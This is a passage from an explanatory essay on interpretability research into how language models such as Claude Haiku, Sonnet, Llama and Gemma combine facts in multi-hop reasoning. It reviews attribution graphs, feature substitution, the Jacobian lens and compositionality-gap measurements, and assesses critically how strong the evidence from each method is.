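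The Texas row matters most for the mediation test. Suppressing the Texas features lowers the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%, while the Dallas, state, capital and "say a capital" groups all stay at about 100% activation. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is therefore still available, but it isn't enough to produce the answer. On this prompt, Haiku's conclusion depends on the intermediate step, Texas.

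The dependence is probably weaker than the size of the drop suggests. Setting a feature to −2 times its normal value changes its contribution three times as much as switching it off would. In the invented example, switching the Dallas feature off would leave the Texas feature with an input of 0.7, which is still above its threshold. Setting the Dallas feature to −8 changes its contribution from 2.8 to −5.6 and gives the Texas feature an input of −4.9, which turns it off.

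Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only in part. So the experiment shows that the Texas features strongly affect the answer, but not how likely "Austin" would be if those features were merely absent and the shortcut could act without interference. Haiku passes the mediation test on this prompt, but the test does not measure how much each route contributes to the answer.

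In the row for "state", suppressing the features barely changes the answer, which suggests that Haiku may activate Texas features whenever "Dallas" appears in a context like this, whether or not the question is about a state. That would be an association between two names, which is a rather weak example of inferring Texas from a description. One of the comparison prompts is evidence against this. Thessaloniki is in modern Greece, but a prompt about the capital of the empire containing Thessaloniki activated features for the Byzantine Empire, so the word "empire" presumably helped to select them. Asking Haiku for the capital of the *country* containing Dallas would be a more direct test.

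### Swapping Texas for another place

To find features to substitute for the Texas ones, Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". A group of California features occupied the position that the Texas features had held. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features at −2 times their normal value and activated the California ones, which changed Haiku's output to "Sacramento". Substitutions for four more places, using features from similar prompts, gave the same kind of result.

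| Place injected | Prompt it came from | Strength of injection | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state containing Oakland | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | The state containing Savannah | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | The province containing Vancouver | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | The country containing Shanghai | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | The empire containing Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

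The proper comparison for the Sacramento result is suppressing Texas alone. Sacramento was not among the six most likely outputs in that experiment, so the California features must have raised its probability. However, it was also one of the model's two main guesses when Dallas was suppressed, so Haiku may tend to fall back on it whenever it loses track of the state. Victoria and Constantinople are stronger evidence because neither is a likely guess for the capital of a state containing Dallas.

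In all five cases the conclusion fits the new entity, so Haiku passes the substitution test on this prompt. But every swap produces a capital city, so the injected features might only be used to look up capitals. Later swaps in newer Claude models address this possibility by using other kinds of questions.

In the table, California and Georgia needed a strength of 2×, while the three places that are not US states needed 8×. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these three may "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active on the Dallas prompt. The prompt still contains the word "state", and at least one of the "say a capital" features specifically promotes the capitals of US states. If this explanation is right, the second hop, from a place to its capital, is partly specialised for US states, though a stronger intervention can make it work for a Canadian province or a former empire.

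A less interesting possibility is that the group for China is weak because the researchers captured less of what Haiku uses to represent China. Ameisen and colleagues found that groups need different strengths depending on how many features they contain and how strongly those features connect to later ones. In an acronym experiment, suppressing a group with only one feature had little effect at −1 times its normal value and a clear effect at −5. Injecting Texas into the Shanghai prompt would help decide between the two explanations. If Texas needed a high strength there, the mismatch with the prompt would be the likelier cause.

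For conceptual-role semantics, either explanation allows the injected states some role in inference. But these results don't establish that Haiku grasps the relation between a region and its capital as generally as a person who can work out the capital of a province as easily as that of a state.

### How far the graph can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and describe them as existence proofs and a biased sample. The Dallas experiment therefore supports the claim that Haiku can represent a bridge entity and use it within a forward pass, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. On the prompts where the method failed, the model may have taken similar steps that the graph missed, or done something else.

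Some of the experimental confirmation is also weaker than it appears. When the researchers suppress a group of features, they fix the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally only after that, so no other part of the network can react to the change before that layer. If the Texas features sit in this range, suppressing Dallas will necessarily lower them by the amount the graph predicts, however Haiku would otherwise have responded. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects come "for free".

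The fall in the Texas features after the suppression of Dallas is therefore poor evidence for the first hop. Later effects, particularly on the output, can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the output the most important check, and the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" or "Constantinople" does not depend on anyone's labels for the features in between. However, the researchers typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, so the swaps are better evidence that a change is possible than of how strong the effect normally is.

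Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict a model's behaviour, using the 18-layer research model. Over 20 prompts, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then disturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way and tracked the changes through later layers. One layer later, the changes had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that a multi-step interaction in a graph may not exist in the underlying model.

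The transcoder's design may distort two-step paths in particular. Since one feature can write to many later layers, it can replace a long chain of computation with a single jump. Ameisen and colleagues give an example that resembles the first hop of the Dallas question, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the graph from transcoders that each covered one layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this back-and-forth.

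*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true workings were known, cross-layer transcoders could rewrite multi-hop circuits as sums of single hops. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it. Common penalties on feature activity made this more likely, because a direct route can use fewer active features. The evidence that the same thing happens in real language models is preliminary.

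If this bias affected the Dallas graph, it would more likely remove a real intermediate step than add a false one. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is therefore more doubtful than the path through Texas, because part of that edge might be a two-step process that the transcoder represents as one step. The swaps also support the path through Texas, since the injected California features would have no intermediate step to act on if the model used only a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

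Attention remains the largest omission from these graphs. Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts on which fixed attention patterns make a graph almost useless. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but omitted the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. The interventions also hold attention fixed, so when California replaces Texas, Haiku draws on the earlier words exactly as it did for Texas. The swap therefore does not show whether California would have led the model to look for different information. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, introduced a way to break attention into interpretable steps as well.

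### The Dallas question in open models

Only Anthropic can look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, so independent checks must use models whose weights are public. Researchers can now do much of this work with shared tools. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets them build attribution graphs and intervene on features. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to announce ready-made cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

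*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a transcoder of about 2.5 million features. It labeled the features by recording which ones responded to short test prompts on topics such as Dallas, Texas and capitals. This produced groups similar to those in Haiku, with labels such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". About 72% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through features, and the rest passed through error nodes and remained unexplained.

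Comparing the Dallas prompt with one about Oakland suggests which steps are general. About 64% of the features carried over. The overlap was roughly 80 to 92% in the early layers and 50% or lower in the late ones, where the model prepares a particular answer. This fits a shared procedure with different contents for the two states. But the evidence comes from reading activations and comparing graphs, without suppressing or swapping features, so it cannot show whether Gemma's answer depends on its Texas features.

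*ADAG (2026)* went further with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger model from Meta, by grouping and labelling the features automatically. It then steered each group, artificially changing its activity, and recorded the model's next word. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. This closely resembles the result in Haiku, where suppressing the capital features also left the model naming the state. In both models, information about the state seems to be available separately from the request for its capital.

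Llama and Haiku differ more when the change concerns the place. Steering a Llama group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, whereas it nearly vanished in Haiku when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed either Dallas or Texas. Llama may rely more on other routes to the answer, or the steering may have been weaker relative to the model's normal activity. Many of the remaining groups had labels about other states and their capitals, and steering them hardly affected the output. For example, steering "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%.

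The "Dallas Texas" group is also a poor match for the groups in Haiku's graph because it combines the subject of the question with the bridge entity. A change in the answer could result from losing Dallas, losing Texas or both. To repeat the mediation test in Llama, a researcher would have to suppress Texas while leaving Dallas active.

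## One intermediate state used in many inferences

Lindsey and colleagues tested their swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku only on questions about capitals. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried swaps on many other kinds of question in three newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "global workspace" of the title comes from a theory of the brain in which many separate processes can use whatever enters one shared store. If a language model works in a similar way, a single state for France could help the model infer the country's capital, language and continent.

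### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens often fails in a network's earlier layers, where the vectors are not yet in the same coordinates as those in the final layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference by measuring how sensitive the final layer is to small changes in an earlier one.

If a researcher nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final vectors at that position and later ones also move a little. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this movement for any small nudge. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts resembling training text:

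$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right].$$

The averaging determines what the lens can find. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a nudge towards spiders should make "8" more likely. Few other texts ask about legs, so that effect mostly disappears in the average. The remaining effect is that the model becomes more likely to write "spider", immediately or later.

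To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual rescaling and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

The result is a ranking of tokens. In the Claude models, it was mostly noise for the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it gave the next word. In between, it often included words found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a question whose answer depended on the colour of Mars, the top word changed across these layers from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens, an older method trained to match the model's final prediction, showed "red" from the start of this middle range and so largely missed the intermediate step.

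Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. These combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

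To swap one entity for another, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, where $s$ is the source and $t$ the target. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the amounts of each vector in the activation, $c = V^\dagger h$. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0)$ and $v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $h = (3.6, 0.8)$ contains three units of spider and one of ant, so $c = (3, 1)$ and $\sigma(c) = (1, 3)$. The swap removes two units of spider and adds two of ant:

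$$(3.6, 0.8) - 2\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4).$$

In a real model, the swap leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. It has very little effect if the activation already contains almost equal amounts of the two entities, which helps explain some of the failures below.

A J-lens vector is a direction that makes the model more likely to write a particular word. In 18 of the 19 open models studied in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the words tested. The vector's definition doesn't refer to inference, and this result doesn't show whether the same direction also helps the model draw conclusions.

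### Spiders, ants and arithmetic

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". If the inserted vector had only made the model more likely to write "ant", that would not explain the "6", so later layers must have used the inserted vector to find the number of legs.

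The researchers then tried 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original entity. The answer that fitted the new entity became the model's top output in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The state could also be in a different language from the answer. In one example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" inside the model changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long".

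The vector for "ant" may already contain some of "six", because the two words often occur together, so the swap could be inserting the answer along with the animal. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, and varied the layers at which they made each swap. If the animal swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of intermediate entities, such as the animal, took effect earlier than swaps of answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

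An arithmetic example is even harder to explain by a hidden answer. Sonnet 4.5 completes "calc: (4+17)*2+7=" with 49, and the J-lens shows the intermediate values 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the top answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). This is only one prompt, but the effect of inserting 63 clearly depended on which step of the reasoning it replaced.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate entity, they averaged activations over prompts with different clues to the entity and different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the entities. They called the result a probe and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. They then used each part to make swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

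| What the researchers swapped | Answer fitted the new entity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two names | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The J-space is the small part of the activation that corresponds to words the model could say, and for these questions it has most of the causal effect on the answer. The remainder had some effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space. This suggests that later layers normally convert information from the remainder into J-space form before using it to answer.

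The probes are also relevant to the many-premises test because the researchers built them by averaging over several different clues. The average worked as a replacement, so the clues probably lead to states with something in common. But an average can hide differences, so this doesn't show that every clue leads to the same state.

### France, China and sixteen questions

The most direct version of the many-conclusions test uses prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in the same way on every prompt, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

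They extended this to four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four questions and four entities. They tested each question with all twelve ordered swaps between its category's entities, for 192 trials in total. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new entity in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

These averages combine very different results. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never succeeded. The country trials tested twelve swaps on four questions each, so with only six failures, at least six swaps must have produced the right conclusion on all four questions. A state used only to look up capitals could not have changed all four answers correctly.

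In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the experiment in three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer, while Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125 are small "looped" models, which run the same layers several times in a forward pass.

| Successful swaps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries (of 48) | 42 | not recorded | 33 | 12 |
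| Months and animals (of 96) | 34 | not recorded | 40 | 13 |
| Number words (of 48) | 0 | not recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 192) | 76 | 80 | 73 | 25 |
| Total at double strength | 101 | not reported | 14 | 2 |

Qwen's total is close to Claude's, so the effect is not limited to Anthropic's models or Anthropic's tests. Wang and Reid also repeated the two-hop swaps in Qwen and succeeded in 47 of 90 trials. Qwen answered only 57 of those 90 questions correctly without a swap, so some of the swaps may have failed because it lacked the relevant facts. A similar problem explains at least part of Huginn's low score, since Huginn answered fewer than half of the sixteen-question prompts correctly to begin with.

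When the swap failed in Claude, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer for the new entity often moved up the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the swap pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which fits the improvement at double strength. The model may instead have a second route to the original answer, which a stronger push overcomes. In that case, the state is only one of several causes of the conclusion.

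Doubling the strength is not a neutral way to decide between them. In the numerical example, it would move the activation to (2, 4), which contains minus one unit of spider and five of ant, a state that ordinary text may never produce. In the looped models, doubling the strength almost eliminated the successes, so a stronger swap is not always more accurate.

The swaps in Claude failed mostly where the original entity was only weakly present in the lens, and number words were the weakest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number may not line up with the J-lens vector for the corresponding word. The arithmetic example gives some support to the first explanation. Replacing the calculated values 21 and 42 affected the answer, but replacing 4 or 17, which were in the prompt, had essentially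 no effect.

Wang and Reid's measurements suggest a third possible explanation, the similarity of the vectors being swapped. In Ouro, the directions for number words were much more alike than those for countries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.36. Exchanging similar vectors changes an activation less. In the spider example, where the cosine is 0.6, the swap moves the activation by 1.8 units, compared with 2.8 if the vectors were perpendicular. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the directions for months were even more alike, at 0.67, and a third of their swaps still worked.

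Under conceptual-role semantics, the result of zero out of 48 is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks number concepts. The country result is much more informative, although it covers only four conclusions, all well-known attributes of a country. Its prompts also name France, so the model doesn't have to infer the country. The two-hop swaps involve entities that the model has to infer, but each tests only one conclusion. Swapping an inferred entity and asking several questions about it would provide the best evidence. Gurnee and colleagues did this in an experiment on languages, described below.

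### What the lens can miss

A J-lens vector belongs to a single token, but many names span several tokens. The lens can show "black" when the model is representing blackmail. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the intermediate step is Tchaikovsky, but swapping the vector for "tch" with the one for "beeth" did not change the answer from "Russian" to "German". Gurnee and colleagues changed the answer by using a "template lens", which builds a vector for a whole word from the model's activations just before it would write that word.

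*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which worked better on five open models. Its swaps promoted the new concept's answer in 27.6 to 60.9% of trials. So at least some failures with the ordinary J-lens come from its limited vocabulary, and entities outside that vocabulary may have much the same kind of role as those in it.

A swap can also fail because it is made at too late a layer. In *MicroLens* (2026), which examines Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, replacing the activation at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan made the model answer "Tokyo" at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 onwards, the answer remained "Moscow", because later positions had already received the information they used from "Russia". For some pairs of words, the lens showed the entity only after swaps had stopped working, so no layer was suitable.

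The lens is also limited as evidence about inferential roles because it ranks words one by one, without the relations between them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank near the top, the lens does not show how the model connects them or whether it represents a claim such as "spiders have eight legs". Block's account needs this structure, since a word gets its role from what it contributes to whole sentences. Wang and Reid add that because the lens is built from effects on the output, it may miss information that the model holds but is not currently using. An entity's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model is not representing it.

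### Reasoning about Spanish and writing in Spanish

In the language experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a short Spanish passage that did not name its language. At the positions of the question that followed, they replaced the model's representation of Spanish with that of French. The same replacement changed the model's answers to four questions.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
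|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Is there a switch of language partway through? | Yes | Yes |

The researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text for the last task. Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. This is close to an ideal many-conclusions test because the model had to infer the language, and one change to the resulting state altered its conclusions about literature, greetings and money.

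But the model did not need the "Spanish" state to write Spanish or to detect a foreign sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. Gurnee and colleagues describe continuation as automatic processing and answering the questions as flexible processing. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. They made the swap only at the positions of the question, so the unaltered Spanish passage was still available, and a model that continues a text can draw directly on its words. The experiment shows that the model can continue the text without relying on the altered state, but not that it would still write Spanish if the swap were made throughout the passage.

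A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. The model read text with line breaks at a regular width, and the researchers replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "65" instead of "46". When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F", although it never wrote the number. When it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as it did without the swap, and no numbers appeared in the lens, so it must have been tracking the width in some other form.

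Gurnee and colleagues then removed much of the J-space's contents by eliminating the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position. They spared directions for words that were already likely outputs, so that the model could still say its answer. Accuracy on the 50 two-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero at the heaviest of three settings. Scores on translation, analogies and summaries fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, grammar judgements and finding an answer in a given text barely changed.

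The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that the J-space carries the intermediate results of an inference that the model doesn't write out.

It is less clear how far simple recall depends on the J-space. Scores on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA fell under ablation, although Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not need the J-space. In Wang and Reid's tests of Qwen, removing the J-lens direction of the entity in the question left 26 of 36 correct answers unchanged, while removing the direction of an unrelated word left all 36 unchanged. A successful France-to-China swap may therefore show that the model *can* get a capital from its J-space state even where it usually has another way to find it.

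Some reasoning also seems to happen outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared runs in which Llama 3.1 8B adopted a value given to it in an arithmetic task with runs in which it did not. Swapping only the part of the activation outside the J-space reduced the adoption rate to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. The rate was still 45 to 47% when only the J-space part was swapped, whether the researchers allowed 5 or 200 J-lens vectors. The lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", yet swapping them had little effect on whether the model accepted the value.

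This is a problem for any proposal that identifies a model's concepts with its J-space states alone, since deciding whether to accept a claim is central to reasoning. The result comes from one small model and one kind of task, but it shows that the division between flexible and automatic processing does not match the division between inference and other processing.

### A concept with a divided role

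If one state for Spanish supports conclusions about authors and currencies while something else guides the writing of Spanish, Block's theory gives some reason to identify the first as the concept, because this J-space state has many of the causal relations that he counts as part of a conceptual role. These abilities are also partly separate in people. For example, a fluent speaker does not choose each verb ending by reasoning from the premise that the conversation is in Spanish.

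Another experiment on Sonnet 4.5 showed a finer division within the model. Gurnee and colleagues gave it sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. Removing the J-lens vector for France from the early part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, the same removal made the model about five times as likely to answer France by mistake. The early state seems to help the model exclude France as an answer, a part of its inferential role that we would miss if we tested only whether the model could name the country.

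A holist such as Rapaport would have to count all these uses, including those outside the J-space. On that view, the Spanish-to-French swap changes part of a larger role rather than replacing one concept with another. The model then names the language as French but continues to write in Spanish, a combination it would not normally have. A selective theorist can accept the J-space state as the concept if it supports the inferences that matter, though someone who thinks that using a language is essential to having a concept of it would not.

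People can usually bring such conflicting states back into agreement. Someone who believed a passage was French would probably change their mind if they noticed they were continuing it in Spanish. Wang and Reid found a limited form of correction in Ouro, which runs its layers four times. When they swapped an entity only on the second pass, the new answer at first rose in the ranking, but in the failed trials it fell back by the fourth pass and the original answer returned to first place. The later passes had recomputed the original entity from the text. Swaps on all the remaining passes succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for the second pass alone. In Ouro, at least, the state both depends on the premises in the text and produces conclusions, and the model can use those premises to restore the state after a researcher changes it.

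## How often the two steps occur across thousands of questions

Lindsey and colleagues took the Dallas prompt from the minority of prompts that their method could explain, and Gurnee and colleagues tried their two-hop swaps on at most 90 questions. Studies with thousands of questions examine each one less closely, but they can show how often a model that has two facts combines them, and how often the bridge entity contributes at all to the answer.

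### The compositionality gap

A model may complete "The performer of *Imagine* is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", yet get "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Written as a rate, it is

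$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both hops right and the two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{questions with both hops right}}.$$

Suppose a model gets both hops right separately for 80 questions out of 100, and correctly answers 48 of those 80 when the hops are combined. It misses 32, so the gap is 32/80, or 40%. The other 20 questions don't count because the model lacked at least one of the facts.

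In the GPT-3 models, the gap did not shrink with size, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap does shrink with size in newer models, up to a point. On four tasks, including naming the capital of the country where a national park is located, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. But the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion parameters (numerical weights) did no better than the one with 70 billion. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its ordinary one.

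The gap is wider for questions with more than two hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions of two to four hops by whether a model could answer the whole question and each of its parts. Their counts for Llama 3 8B imply a gap of 41% for two hops and 59% for both three and four. For GPT-J, an older model, the figures are 56%, 73% and 81%.

Some wrong answers suggest that the model completed the first hop but not the second. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered nearly every individual hop correctly but completed only about half of the chains. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Haiku likewise answered "Texas" to the Dallas prompt when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its "capital" features.

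The gap measures only whether a model's answers are correct, not how it reached them. Some correct answers will have come from shortcuts, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, treat as a major problem for such evaluations. So models could be failing to combine facts more often than the gap suggests.

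### Measuring each hop separately

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues published the first large attempt to measure the two hops inside a model. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts built from the public database Wikidata. The prompts are of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "president of anthem's country". They tested three sizes of Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

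For the first hop, Yang and colleagues used their logit-lens measure of the bridge entity, which they call the entity recall score. If $e_1$ is the bridge entity and $h_\ell$ the residual stream at the last token of the description after layer $\ell$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EntRec}_\ell(e_1) = \log \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)_{\text{first token of } e_1}.$$

The researchers compared this score on "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, with the score on two altered prompts that no longer describe him. One changed the subject from "Superstition" to "Thriller". The other kept the subject and changed the relation from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". The second comparison helps address the worry that the score only reflects which names occur near the song's title, because both prompts contain that title.

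The second hop needs a measure of whether the model uses the bridge entity. Let $p_2$ be the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop prompt, and $p_1$ its probabilities after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The consistency score is high when the two agree:

$$\mathrm{Cnst} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p_1(w)\log p_2(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p_2(w)\log p_1(w).$$

Suppose the model considers only two tokens and gives "Lula" a probability of 0.8 after the one-hop prompt and 0.5 after the two-hop prompt. The score is then −0.80. If the two-hop probability rises to 0.6, the score rises to −0.68.

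Yang and colleagues then nudged $h_\ell$ in the direction that most increases the entity recall score and checked whether consistency started to rise too. If a stronger representation of Stevie Wonder brings the two predictions closer together, the model is presumably using that representation for the second hop. A model with the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother can still pass if its predictions on both prompts move towards the same wrong name. This is reasonable for a test of inferential role, since people also draw inferences from false beliefs.

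| Share of prompts, at the best layer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another subject | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Consistency rises when recall rises | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The evidence for the first hop is substantial and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second hop is moderate and does not grow. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why increasing GPT-3's size had not closed its compositionality gap.

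A model with no two-hop ability would score 50%, so these percentages make the effect look more common than it is. If the nudge has a real effect on some prompts and a random effect on the rest, a rate of 64% would mean a real effect on only 28% of prompts, because half of the other 72% would pass by chance. By the same calculation, the 78% for the first hop in the largest model would mean 56%. The measures also count only the direction of a change, so a prompt can pass even if the effect is far too small to alter the answer. However, each test nudges a single layer at a single position. A model could spread the two steps more widely, and Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a possible lower bound.

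The averages combine types of question with very different rates. For "president of anthem's country", in all three models, the first-hop rate with a changed subject was at least 92% and the second-hop rate was at least 82%. The number of types with a first-hop rate above 80% rose from 18 of the 52 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest, but the number with a second-hop rate above 80% fell from ten to five.

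Yang and colleagues also counted how often both tests succeeded on the same prompt. In the smallest model this rate peaked at 46%. Chance alone would give 25%, but if the two hops were independent, their separate success rates would give 45% (0.71 × 0.64). The peaks may come from different layers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that prompts with a visible first hop are more likely to have a second.

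### Turning a hidden state into text

The entity recall score measures only the first token of a name. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) avoided this limit by having a language model describe its own vectors in words.

A researcher first runs the model on a prompt and saves the vector at one token and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, which lists names such as Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder, "x". During this run, the researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one. The model continues the pattern by naming and describing what the vector appears to represent.

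In Vicuna 13B, an open model based on Llama, the vector for the final token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" gradually incorporated more of the earlier words. Vectors from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. The layer 5 vector produced text about the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the layer 6 vector produced text about Diana herself.

The second prompt does not contain the original question, so no more information from the question can enter after the transfer. But the layers that process the transferred vector can add facts. For example, a vector that represents only "Dallas" might become "Texas" during the second run. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues say, the method shows what later computation can get out of a vector, which may be more than the vector stores.

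### A bridge entity that arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for where each hop occurs. They started with 82,020 two-hop questions and discarded those a model could answer with the subject or the first relation deleted. For each of six models, they then compared questions it answered correctly with questions it missed despite knowing both hops. The resulting sets had between 172 and 656 questions.

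They counted a vector as encoding an entity if any of three sampled texts named it, and they tried inserting the vector at every layer of the second prompt. By this generous standard, they recovered the bridge entity at the last token of the description in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The answer usually appeared in later layers, at the last token of the whole prompt. To check that information travels between these two positions, they blocked attention from one to the other over seven layers at a time and also looked for the bridge entity at the end of the prompt. With at least one of these methods, they found relevant information passing between the positions in 71 to 97% of cases, typically in the middle layers.

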